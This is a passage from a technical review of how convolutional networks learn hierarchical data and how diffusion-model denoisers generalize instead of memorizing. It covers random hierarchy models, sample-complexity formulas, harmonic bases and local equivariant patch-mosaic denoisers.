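Class 1 can produce PQ, which can produce abbb. Generating an input takes three choices between two rules, so each class has eight inputs. How similar two inputs are does not determine whether they share a label. The inputs abbb and caac differ at every position, but both come from PQ and so belong to class 1. Changing only the first symbol of abbb gives bbbb, which belongs to a different class.

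A learner that sees only inputs and labels can still discover the rules by counting how many inputs of each class start with each pair:

| First pair | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 2 |
| ca | 2 | 2 |
| bb | 0 | 2 |
| ac | 0 | 2 |
| cb | 2 | 0 |
| ba | 2 | 0 |

Synonyms have identical counts, so the learner can group ab with ca, bb with ac, and cb with ba without observing P, Q or R. Counting the second pairs gives the same groups. Once the learner replaces each pair with its group's symbol, the input has two symbols instead of four, and the learner has only four combinations left to learn. In a deeper grammar, the learner repeats this at every level.

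### How many examples reveal the synonyms

Synonyms have the same correlation with the label, because the class influences a group only through the feature that produces it. But the counts fluctuate in a finite training set, so the learner can identify synonyms only once these fluctuations are smaller than the differences between groups that are not synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the required number of examples in three steps.

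1. Within a class, L choices among m rules determine the group at a given position, so there are m^L equally likely sequences of choices. They lead to mv possible groups, or about m^L/(mv) sequences per group. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from group to group by a relative amount of about 1/√(m^L/(mv)). This is the signal.
2. A training set of n examples contains about n/(n_c m v) examples of each combination of a class and a group. The relative sampling error is therefore about 1/√(n/(n_c m v)). This is the noise.
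3. The signal exceeds the noise when n/(n_c m v) is larger than m^L/(mv), which means that

n > n_c m^L.

Since m^L equals d^(ln m/ln s), the number of examples grows as a power of the input size d. It does not depend on the vocabulary size v.

With 8 classes, m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the input has 8 symbols, and the grammar can produce all 8^8 = 16,777,216 possible strings. Within a class, 512 sequences of choices lead to 64 possible pairs, or 8 sequences per pair on average, so the frequencies of the pairs vary by about 1/√8, or 35%. To reduce the sampling error to the same level, the training set needs 8 examples for each of the 512 combinations of class and pair. That is 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. A fourth level would double the input to 16 symbols and raise the requirement to 32,768 examples and the number of possible inputs to about 2.8 × 10^14.

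The estimate treats the choices as independent, but Cagnetta and colleagues obtain the same formula from a fuller calculation when the numbers of classes and synonyms are large. In the example with 8 classes, the data fill the whole input space, a change to one symbol can change the label, and the label depends on every symbol, so none of the usual explanations for how learning avoids the curse of dimensionality applies.

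### What trained networks learn

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula by training networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on many such grammars. Their CNNs had filters that matched the groups. They counted a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of the error of random guessing. The table shows the results and the formulas' values for the example with 8 classes. The experiments with two-layer and kernel-regime networks used grammars with only two levels.

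| Network | Examples needed | With 8 classes, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CNN | about n_c m^L | about 4,096 |
| Deep fully connected network (FCN) | about s^L n_c m^L | about 33,000 |
| Two-layer FCN | a large fraction of all possible inputs | millions |
| Deep CNN in the kernel regime | error stays high even with nearly all inputs | not learned |

On this task, depth and feature learning matter more than convolution. A deep fully connected network also avoids the curse of dimensionality, and convolutional wiring that matches the data's hierarchy reduces the number of examples needed by a further factor of about s^L, the number of input symbols. In the kernel regime, even a CNN with this matching wiring fails. Its error falls at first because its kernel can also use local correlations with the label, then levels off because the network cannot build new features from the groups it has detected.

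To check whether the networks had learned the synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every group in an input with a random synonym and measured how much each layer's activity changed. They divided this change by the typical difference between two unrelated inputs, so a value near 0 means that the layer's activity barely depends on which synonym is present. In the second layer of the CNNs, this value and the test error both dropped at about n_c m^L training examples. In the grammar with 8 classes, the third layer also became insensitive to synonyms one level up, and the fourth layer to those at the top. These changes all happened at about the same training set size, which suggests that the lowest level is the bottleneck.

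Gradient descent can find the synonyms by effectively counting how often each group occurs with each class. Cagnetta and colleagues show this for a network with one hidden layer that receives a single group as input. The first gradient step changes a unit's response to a group by an amount that depends only on these frequencies. With enough data, synonyms have the same frequencies, so the unit responds to them in the same way.

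Weight sharing does not reduce the number of examples needed for this step, because averaging the frequencies over all s^(L−1) positions, as a CNN does, weakens the signal and the noise by the same factor. An algorithm that clusters the responses after each gradient step needs fewer examples, about √n_c m^L, or about 1,450 in the example with 8 classes, because it compares the frequencies for all classes at once. Whether ordinary training can learn from as few examples is an open question.

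This mechanism fails when groups are not correlated with labels. Cagnetta and colleagues constructed grammars in which every group was equally common in every class. Deep CNNs whose structure matched the grammar's tree then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest such grammar is the parity task, in which the label is the product of a string of 1s and −1s. A network structured as a binary tree can compute this product but has no obvious way to learn it.

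### A proof for training one layer at a time

The idea that hierarchical data require deep methods is older than this model. *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* (Mossel, 2016) studied how to label data points related by a family tree, like the DNA sequences of species, when only some of the labels are given. For suitable parameters, an efficient algorithm that reconstructs the tree succeeds, while algorithms that use only how often each letter occurs with each label do barely better than guessing. In 2018 Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed an algorithm that alternates gradient steps with clustering and relies on correlations between small patches and the label. Neither paper shows that gradient descent alone can train a deep network on such data.

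In January 2026, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues) gave a proof for a form of gradient descent that trains a deep CNN one layer at a time, starting at the input.

1. The layer learns to predict the label from the first group alone. This is ridge regression, which gradient descent reliably solves. The output approaches the list of class probabilities given that group, which is the same for all synonyms.
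2. A fixed, random nonlinear map turns nearly equal outputs into nearly equal vectors, and clearly different outputs into nearly perpendicular ones. This has the same effect as clustering the synonyms.
3. The next layer takes these vectors as its input symbols and repeats the procedure one level up.

To distinguish two groups at the lowest level, a learner must detect a difference of about m^(−L/2) between their class probabilities, which takes on the order of m^L examples. Each higher layer needs m times fewer examples than the one below it. Ren and colleagues prove that errors do not build up from layer to layer and that m^((1+o(1))L) examples are enough in total, where o(1) is a term that goes to zero as the input grows.

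The proof assumes that the network's designer knows the group size s, that no group can come from two different features, and that every possible group occurs reasonably often. It also assumes that any two groups that are not synonyms differ enough in their class probabilities. Ren and colleagues prove that random rules satisfy this last condition with high probability if the first symbol of each group is evenly distributed and m, v and s grow slowly with the input size.

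Practical training instead updates all layers together and uses the whole input. The guarantee is also purely asymptotic. In the 8-class example, the conditions in the proof would require more than two billion training examples, over 100 times the number of possible inputs. Ren and colleagues do not prove that shallow networks need exponentially many examples, so that half of the comparison still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

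### Why stability to deformations comes with accuracy

The parts of an object in a photograph can move slightly without changing what the object is. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds this freedom to the model by putting empty space around the features. Each feature occupies one of s_0 + 1 cells, chosen at random, and the other s_0 cells stay empty. With s_0 = 1, the pair ab can appear as a·b·, a··b, ·ab· or ·a·b, where dots mark empty cells. An empty cell produces only empty cells on the level below. An input of (s(s_0 + 1))^L cells therefore contains only s^L features, for example 8 features in 64 cells when s = 2, s_0 = 1 and L = 3.

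Moving the features within their allotted cells is a discrete version of a small deformation, and it never changes the label. Tomasini and Wyart measured how sensitive trained networks were to these movements and to exchanges of synonyms. Both sensitivities fell at the same training set size as the test error. This was true of simple CNNs, locally connected networks (LCNs), standard architectures such as ResNet and EfficientNet, and even FCNs.

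This result may explain why Petrini and colleagues found that image classifiers with low relative sensitivity to deformations also have low test error. All versions of a high-level feature, whatever their synonyms and positions, have the same correlation with the label. A network that groups them by this correlation learns to ignore both exchanges of synonyms and small movements at the same time. Stability to deformations would then be a sign that the network has learned the hierarchy, and need not cause its accuracy. Tomasini and Wyart could not test this fully on photographs because there was no established way to exchange synonyms in a real image. They suggest using diffusion models for these exchanges.

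The empty cells also make weight sharing more valuable. In simulations, the number of examples needed was proportional to

LCN: s^(L/2) (s_0 + 1)^L n_c m^L

CNN: (s_0 + 1)² n_c m^L.

With s_0 = 1, going from three levels to six raises the LCN's factor, (s_0 + 1)^L, from 8 to 64, while the CNN's factor stays at 4. An LCN always applies a given first-layer weight to the same cell, which contains a feature in only one of every (s_0 + 1)^L inputs. A CNN applies each weight at many positions in each input, so the weight is applied to features far more often. This explains why the CNN does better, but Tomasini and Wyart leave open why its factor is quadratic. Both formulas are fits to simulations, though a heuristic argument supports the one for LCNs.

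### Convolutional networks and transformers

Weight sharing also helps on data without empty space if the task is to predict a missing symbol instead of a class. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from all the others. The network has to find synonyms through their correlation with the last symbol, which weakens rapidly with their distance from it in the tree.

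A network that has to identify the groups at each position separately needs enough data to detect the weak correlations of the most distant ones. A network that applies the same rules everywhere can learn them from a group near the last symbol, where the correlation is strongest. It can then replace distant groups with higher-level features, which are closer to the last symbol in the tree and more strongly correlated with it. The numbers of examples needed to discover the features up to ℓ levels above the input are about

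position by position: v m^(2ℓ+1)/(1 − f)

with shared rules: v m^(ℓ+2)/(1 − f),

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of all possible groups that the grammar uses. For v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, discovering three levels takes about 350,000 examples position by position but only about 22,000 with shared rules. The theory also predicts how quickly the test loss approaches its lowest possible value. In this example, the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−1/2) without shared rules and as n^(−1) with them, so halving it takes four times as much data in one case and twice as much in the other.

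Deep CNNs improved at the faster predicted rate and transformers at the slower one, for several values of m and v. The optimizer did not cause the difference, since a transformer trained with SGD instead of Adam improved at the same slower rate. LCNs matched CNNs while learning the features one level above the input, where the two formulas agree, then improved at the transformers' rate.

Cagnetta and colleagues attribute most of the CNNs' later advantage to weight sharing. Transformers also share weights across positions, but their architecture does not specify which symbols to group, so the CNNs' faster rate seems to require both locality and weight sharing.

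The comparison favors CNNs because their filters matched the tree exactly. The transformers were also simplified, without the feedforward layers that normally go between attention layers. Cagnetta and colleagues caution that less regular data might suit transformers better.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), a later study of the same model, lists the fixed tree and the random rules among its simplifying assumptions. The fixed tree is clearly unrealistic for images, since the parts of an object vary in size and position, and the pixels that belong together are not known in advance.

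*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) relaxes this assumption by letting each feature produce either two or three symbols. A string then has between 2^L and 3^L symbols, and the learner has to work out where each group begins and ends. The grouping can be ambiguous, since abc may be a group of three or the pair ab followed by the start of another group.

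Parley and colleagues propose an algorithm that infers the pairs from their correlation with the label and then subtracts the contribution of the pairs to find the groups of three. They prove that it recovers the rules from exact statistics when the vocabulary is very large. Estimating these statistics from data takes on the order of

(2/p²)^(L−1) v m_3 m_2^(L−1)

examples, where p is the probability of producing two symbols, and m_2 and m_3 are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules per feature. For p = 1/2, each additional level multiplies the requirement by 8m_2. This is still polynomial in the typical length of a string.

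Parley and colleagues conjecture that trained deep networks need about as many examples, and the error curves of CNNs and transformers agreed with the predicted dependence on vocabulary size. With three levels, the CNN needed fewer examples than the transformer, but only by a constant factor. Because they studied classification, the faster rate of CNNs in predicting a missing symbol may depend on either the fixed tree or the task. Their grammars still have the same number of levels in every branch, while real objects need not.

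Random rules matter because they almost always create some correlation between small groups and the label. Photographs have such correlations too, at least in simple data sets. Bietti's sums over separate patches classified most CIFAR-10 images correctly, which would have been impossible if patches were uncorrelated with the labels. But this does not show that the patches form groups of synonyms, or that the correlations are strong enough at every level of the hierarchy.

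As a rough check, Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula n_c m^L to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need on this data set. However, they chose these values because they seemed reasonable, and the result depends heavily on them. With four levels, the formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000 examples, and the upper figure is ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

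## Why results about classification do not settle denoising and generation

When convolutional networks denoise or generate images, they output a whole image instead of a label. Some of the earlier results carry over, but unlike a classifier, which can fit its training set perfectly and still generalize, an image generator that does so can only copy its training images.

### Denoising, the score and generation

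A denoiser estimates a clean image x from a noisy image y = x + z, where z is independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² at each pixel. Many clean images could have led to the same y. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. This average is the posterior mean, E[x | y].

For example, suppose that a pixel is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that noise of variance 1 turns it into 0.5. The original value was then 1 with probability 73% and −1 with probability 27%, so the posterior mean is 0.46, which is not a value that a clean pixel can have. For the same reason, the best estimate of a very noisy photograph is blurry.

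Let p_σ(y) be the probability density of noisy images. The score is its log gradient, ∇ log p_σ(y), which points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable fastest. Tweedie's formula connects the score to the posterior mean:

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y).

The proof starts from the density p_σ(y), which is the average of the Gaussian density g(y − x) over all clean images x. Differentiating g(y − x) with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Dividing the gradient of p_σ(y) by p_σ(y) gives the score, which is therefore the posterior mean of (x − y)/σ². A network that has learned to denoise has also learned the score.

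A diffusion model uses the score to generate images. It starts from pure noise and follows the equation

dy/dσ = (y − f(y))/σ

as σ falls to almost zero, where f(y) is the network's denoised estimate. Lowering σ by 10% moves the image about a tenth of the way toward that estimate. The first estimates are blurry, but each step leaves less noise and so fewer plausible clean images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, show that the network's excess denoising error, added up over all noise levels, limits how far the generated distribution can be from the true one. Learning to generate photographs therefore amounts to learning to denoise them optimally at every noise level.

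### What an image output changes

Global pooling helps a classifier by discarding position, but a denoiser must output each pixel in its original position, so it needs equivariance instead of invariance. It also needs the fine detail that pooling and strides remove. The usual architecture is the U-Net, a CNN that shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them, with direct connections that pass the detailed early maps to later layers.

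Elesedy and Zaidi's formula also covers equivariant functions, so weight sharing still lowers the error. But a convolutional denoiser applies the same final filter at every output pixel, so the finding that weight sharing has no effect in infinitely wide networks without pooling does not carry over to denoising.

The output also has as many dimensions as the image, 1,024 for a 32 by 32 grayscale picture, and most of them have little to do with the image's class. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) compares denoisers with and without access to the class label. Their outputs were so similar that the researchers had to magnify the difference 500 times to display it. Theories of how a network finds features that predict a label therefore explain little about how it finds features that restore an image.

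### The ideal denoiser copies its training set

A network never sees the true distribution of photographs, only n training images x_1 to x_n. The function with the lowest squared error on noisy versions of these images is the ideal denoiser, and it has a closed form:

f(y) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n,

where each weight w_i is proportional to exp(−‖y − x_i‖²/(2σ²)) and the weights add up to 1. Suppose there are two training images at squared distances of 100 and 110 from y. At σ = 10 the nearer one has 51% of the weight, and at σ = 1 it has 99.3%. As the noise falls, the output approaches the nearest training image, so a diffusion model that uses the ideal denoiser ends up at a training image. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that this happens unless n grows exponentially with the dimension.

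Many classifiers can fit the same training set perfectly, but only one function minimizes the denoising loss on a training set, and it memorizes the training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, conclude that theories of how networks can fit their training data perfectly and still generalize do not apply to diffusion models. A diffusion model generalizes only if it does not reach the minimum loss, so a theory has to explain how the trained model differs from the function that does.

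In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) identified the noise levels at which this departure matters. They trained one network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on 50,000, then generated images with one network while substituting the other over part of the noise range. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The table shows the percentage of copies.

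| Noise levels handled by the other network | Mainly the 1,000-image network | Mainly the 50,000-image network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 0 |
| σ above 8.4 | 93.0 | 0 |
| σ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0 | 92.2 |
| σ below 0.14 | 91.0 | 0 |

Even the network that memorized its training images was far from the ideal denoiser. When both denoised test images with little noise (σ below 0.3), the ideal denoiser almost always returned a copy of a training image. The network did so most often at medium noise, about 26% of the time, and almost never at the lowest noise levels.

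### Networks trained on different faces converge

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether a denoiser depends on the particular images in its training set. They reduced face photographs from the CelebA collection to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and trained two U-Nets, each with 7.6 million weights, on subsets with no image in common. They then generated an image with each network, starting from the same noise.

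When trained on 1 to 100 images, each network reproduced images from its own subset. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their nearest training images, and the denoising error was the same on training and test images. A second architecture, a plain 21-layer CNN, converged in the same way when trained on subsets of 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels.

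The agreement between the two networks is stronger evidence of generalization than a small gap between training and test error, because it compares the learned functions directly. A learner with no inductive bias would need a number of images exponential in the dimension to reach the same agreement. Some pairs of outputs still diverge halfway through generation. The agreement also doesn't establish that the shared function is correct, since two networks with the same bias could learn the same wrong function.

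### Shrinkage in harmonic bases

To find out what the networks had learned, Kadkhodaie and colleagues drew on a classical idea. As *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) explains, older denoisers rewrite the image in a basis where a few coefficients contain most of the picture while the noise spreads evenly over all of them. They then shrink the small coefficients. If the clean image has coefficient c in some direction, the best factor by which to multiply the noisy coefficient is

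λ = c²/(c² + σ²).

A coefficient three times as large as the noise keeps 90% of its size, and one a third as large as the noise keeps 10%. If the kth largest squared coefficient scales as k^(−(α+1)), the squared error scales as σ^(2α/(α+1)). With α = 4, halving σ divides the error by about 3.

A network's Jacobian, the matrix of the effects of each input pixel on each output pixel, provides an implicit basis. The networks have no additive constants, so multiplying the Jacobian at y by y gives exactly the denoised image. The Jacobian's eigenvectors act as the basis and its eigenvalues as the factors λ, and both can change from image to image. For the true posterior mean, the Jacobian is a covariance matrix divided by σ² and therefore symmetric. This holds only approximately for a trained network, a limitation that *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) also acknowledges.

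In the networks trained on faces, the eigenvectors were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions, with higher frequencies at smaller λ. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. To test such bases, they trained networks on artificial images of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, for which mathematicians know the best possible rate at which error can fall with the noise. The networks' error fell at close to that rate. Hand-designed bases called bandlets achieve the same rate on these images, but according to *Beyond sparse denoising in frames* (2025) they have been less effective on photographs, whose geometry is more complex.

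### Image classes that do not suit this bias

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on four classes of images for which other bases are better than harmonic ones. If a network used harmonic bases only because they suit faces, it should not use them on these images.

| Training images | What an optimal denoiser does at low noise | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| One face at varying brightness | keeps 1 direction | also kept harmonic patterns |
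| Sine waves of one frequency, varying in phase and strength | keeps 2 directions | also kept harmonic patterns |
| Disks varying in position, size and two brightness levels | keeps 5 directions | also kept waves along the edge and in the background |
| Faces with the pixels scrambled in the same way | unscrambles, denoises and scrambles again | had a much higher error than on ordinary faces |

With the disks, the number of unnecessary directions grew as the noise fell, so the network's error moved further from the optimum. The scrambled faces are the clearest evidence that the architecture matters. Scrambling loses no information, and the optimal error is the same as for ordinary faces.

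Kadkhodaie and colleagues neither define these bases formally nor prove that CNNs prefer them. They suggest that the waves come from convolution, whose eigenvectors are sinusoids, and that the waves adapt to contours because convolution interacts with the max(0, u) nonlinearity. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports similar image-dependent waves in an untrained diffusion network, which supports the idea that they come from the architecture.

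### What untrained networks can do

Earlier experiments had shown that a convolutional architecture favors natural images before being trained on any. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, gave a U-Net with two million random weights a fixed random input and trained it to output a single noisy photograph. The network fitted the underlying image before the noise, though it could eventually reproduce both. It was much slower to fit white noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled. Stopping after 1,800 steps gave denoised images with an average PSNR of 29.22 decibels over nine photographs. (PSNR measures accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error.) Averaging outputs within and across two runs raised this to 31.00, close to the 31.42 of CBM3D, a leading hand-designed method.

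Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, proved a version of this effect for a network with one hidden layer and a fixed smoothing filter. Gradient descent fits each frequency i of the image separately. After τ steps with learning rate η, it has fitted a fraction

1 − (1 − η s_i²)^τ

of that frequency, where s_i depends only on the filter and is larger for low frequencies. If η s_i² is 0.1 for one frequency and 0.001 for another, 50 steps fit 99.5% of the first and 5% of the second. For an image of n pixels that contains only the p lowest frequencies, stopping at the right time leaves about 2p/n of the noise energy, or a tenth for n = 300 and p = 15. The guarantee requires an unrealistic width. To keep the additional relative error below ε, the number of channels must exceed a constant times n/ε⁸, and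 for n = 300 and ε = 0.1 that is 30 billion times the constant.

Smoothing seems to matter more here than learned convolution. When Heckel and Soltanolkotabi used only trainable filters, the network fitted an image barely faster than noise, and the difference disappeared as the network grew. *Pooling-Based Context Modeling for Convolution-Free Deep Image Prior* (2026) proves that a simplified network that uses pooling instead of spatial convolution has a limited ability to fit noise.

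*The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) compares early stopping to a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. This comparison cannot fully explain trained denoisers, because a low-pass filter blurs edges and treats all images alike, whereas the bases that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found follow the edges of each image.

### Memorization sets in late

The untrained networks had to be stopped early to avoid fitting the noise, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that diffusion models also benefit from early stopping. They trained U-Nets with four million weights on 128 to 32,768 grayscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. The quality of the generated images peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the training set size n. Copies of training images began to appear only after about 300n steps, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 10 million for 32,768.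 By these figures, memorization starts before quality peaks only when there are fewer than about 330 faces.

The delay in memorization was still proportional to the number of training images, n, when every step used the whole training set, so larger training sets do not delay memorization merely because the network sees each image less often. Doubling the network's width halved both times, so the minimum number of faces stayed roughly the same.

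Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first, because the ideal denoiser at low noise changes abruptly between training images. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, work this out in the kernel regime, where the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. Training pairs each image with many different samples of noise, which creates two groups of eigenvalues when n is proportional to the dimension d but much larger. The patterns in the first group describe the distribution as a whole, and those in the second describe the noise around individual training images. The second group's patterns take longer to learn by a factor of order n/d.

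The same two groups appeared in a convolutional kernel applied to faces and in an ordinary U-Net. When Urfin and colleagues trained a U-Net on 256 faces and penalized the second group, the network produced no copies in 10,000 steps. Without the penalty, about half of its outputs were copies.

Training time is unlikely to be the only cause of generalization. Kadkhodaie and colleagues report training for 1,000 passes through the data in batches of 512, so the number of training steps grew in proportion to the size of the training set. If the number of steps before memorization begins grew in the same proportion, the networks trained on 1,000 and 100,000 faces would have been equally close to memorizing. But only the network trained on 1,000 faces produced distorted copies. Limited capacity may explain the difference, since Bonnaire and colleagues also expect that above some training set size,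 a given network cannot represent the ideal denoiser however long it trains.

Early stopping does not remove all influence of individual training images either. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 faces. The networks' outputs became more alike at first, but while test error was still falling, each network's outputs began to drift toward the images it was trained on. Networks stopped at the lowest test error, the usual stopping point, therefore already had this bias, although almost none of their outputs counted as copies.

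### What training time leaves to the architecture

Late memorization does not require convolution. The theorems of Urfin and colleagues concern kernels that depend only on the inner product of two images, as the kernels of fully connected networks do. Scrambling the pixels of all images in the same way leaves every inner product unchanged, so the theorems' predictions are the same for ordinary and scrambled faces. The U-Nets of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, however, did much worse on scrambled faces. Training dynamics can explain why a network has not yet copied its training set, but what it has learned by then also depends on its architecture.

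Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models do not memorize because the time this takes grows with the training set until it exceeds any reasonable budget. When they trained U-Nets on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, this time grew in proportion to the number of images. They think the open problem is what a network learns before it starts to memorize. Capacity alone does not determine this, because their larger networks memorized sooner but also produced better images before that point.

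These experiments kept the architecture fixed because architectures are difficult to compare in a controlled way, so they cannot separate the effect of convolution from that of training. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) notes that no known theory predicts where memorization gives way to generalization for arbitrary architectures and data. A more tractable approach for convolution is to keep the training set and the squared error but allow only local, equivariant denoisers, because the best of these also has a closed form.

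## Denoisers that are local and translation equivariant

A diffusion model that used the ideal denoiser would generate copies of its training images, but a convolutional network with a limited receptive field can't compute that denoiser. Each of the network's output pixels depends only on a patch of the input (locality), and the same rule applies at every position (translation equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derive the best denoiser that satisfies both constraints. It has an explicit formula, needs no training, and predicts much of what small convolutional diffusion models generate from a given starting noise.

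### The best denoiser under each constraint

Suppose that the denoiser only has to be translation equivariant, and that images wrap around at the edges. Its error on a shifted training image is then the same as on the original, so adding all the shifted copies to the training set does not change which equivariant denoiser is best. No denoiser of any kind has a lower error on this enlarged set than its ideal denoiser, which happens to be equivariant. The best equivariant denoiser is therefore

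f(y) = Σ_k Σ_g w_{k,g} (g·x_k), with w_{k,g} proportional to exp(−‖y − g·x_k‖²/(2σ²)),

where k runs over the training images, g runs over the shifts, and the weights add up to 1. A diffusion model that uses this denoiser generates shifted training images. At 32 by 32 pixels, each training image has 1,024 shifted versions, and none of them shows anything new.

Locality has a larger effect. Let y_(i) be the patch of the noisy image centered on pixel i, and let x_{k,(i)} be the patch at the same place in training image k. If output pixel i may depend only on y_(i), one can minimize the squared error separately for each pixel. The result is

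f_i(y) = Σ_k w_{k,i} x_{k,i}, with w_{k,i} proportional to exp(−‖y_(i) − x_{k,(i)}‖²/(2σ²)).

The only difference from the ideal denoiser is that the distance is measured over a patch around each pixel instead of the whole image, so each pixel has its own weights. Suppose there are two training images and σ = 1. One patch of a noisy image is at a squared distance of 40 from the first training image and 50 from the second, while a patch far away is at 50 from the first and 40 from the second. The first training image then has 99.3% of the weight at the center of the first patch and 0.7% at the center of the other. If the rest of the noisy image is equally close to both training images, the ideal denoiser gives each a weight of 50% at every pixel.

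With both constraints, the denoiser applies a single function to every patch. Finding the best one is an ordinary regression problem: predict a clean pixel from the noisy patch around it, using examples from all positions in all training images. The solution is

f_i(y) = Σ_k Σ_j w_{k,j} x_{k,j}, with w_{k,j} proportional to exp(−‖y_(i) − x_{k,(j)}‖²/(2σ²)).

Here j runs over all positions, so the patch around pixel i can match a training patch from any position. Each weight is the probability that y_(i) is a noisy version of that training patch, if all training patches are equally likely beforehand. A training set of 10,000 32-by-32-pixel images provides about 10 million patches.

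Subtracting y from f(y) and dividing by σ² gives the corresponding approximation to the score. Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting generators the local score machine and the equivariant local score machine. (They also shrink the image as they add noise, which only rescales the formulas.)

### Generated images are mosaics of training patches

As the noise falls, the denoiser gives more weight to a training patch that resembles a patch of the generated image. This pulls the generated patch closer to the training patch, which raises the weight further. With the ideal denoiser, this feedback selects one training image for the whole picture, but distant parts of the picture can settle on different training images when the denoiser is local.

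Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the generated image and its rate of change both converge as the noise goes to zero, every pixel in the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. In the proof, the rate of change is (y − f(y))/σ, which can stay finite as σ goes to zero only if y − f(y) also goes to zero. At the same time, all the weight at each pixel moves to the closest training patch, so f_i(y) becomes that patch's central pixel.

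The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Every training patch is entirely black or entirely white, so the closest match to a black-and-white patch is the one with the color of most of its nine pixels. An image is locally consistent if every pixel is black or white and has the majority color of the patch centered on it. A lone white pixel on a black background fails this test because the other eight pixels in its patch are black. Vertical bands at least two pixels wide pass because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch share the center pixel's color. Dividing a 32-pixel-wide image into 16 two-pixel bands and coloring each black or white already gives 2^16 = 65,536 consistent images, while the ideal denoiser can generate only two.

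Patch mosaics may also help explain why Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks learned nearly the same denoiser from separate sets of faces. Two large sets of photographs contain similar small patches even if they have no photograph in common.

### What the edges of the image reveal

Zero padding breaks exact equivariance because a noisy pixel is almost never exactly zero, so zeros in a patch show how far it is from the edge. Kamb and Ganguli adapt the formula by letting each patch match only training patches that overlap the edge in the same way. A patch in a corner can match only patches from the same position, while a patch along an edge can match patches at the same distance from that edge.

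With 5 by 5 patches in a 32 by 32 image, 784 of the 1,024 positions have patches without padding, and these positions share all their training patches. Another 224 positions lie along an edge, and the remaining 16 are near a corner and share patches with no other position. Larger patches reveal more about position. With 17 by 17 patches, only 256 positions have patches without padding.

To test how much the padding matters, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks whose filters wrap around at the edges. On MNIST, both these networks and the matching formula produced images that looked more like textures and less like single digits.

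### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on two types of network without attention layers, which would let distant parts of the image exchange information directly. One was a small ResNet with a 17 by 17 pixel receptive field, and the other was a U-Net whose receptive field covers the whole image. They trained both on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and 32 by 32 pixel CelebA faces. They then generated 100 images with each network and compared them with the formula's predictions from the same starting noise.

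The formula needs a patch size that changes with the noise level. The region of the image that influences a network's output is wide when the noise is strong and shrinks to about 3 by 3 pixels at the end. Kamb and Ganguli therefore chose, for each noise level, the patch size that made the formula best match the network's denoising on separate examples. They had no way to predict these sizes. They suggest that the patches shrink because large ones are too distinct from one another at low noise, so a network would have to represent too many separate cases. The U-Net's architecture doesn't force its patches to shrink, and other researchers attribute this locality to the statistics of the images.

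The table shows the median r², which measures how much of the variation in a network's pixel values each formula accounts for. All the networks in it use zero padding, and the column for both constraints includes the correction for edges.

| Network | Data set | Local and equivariant | Local only | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
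| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
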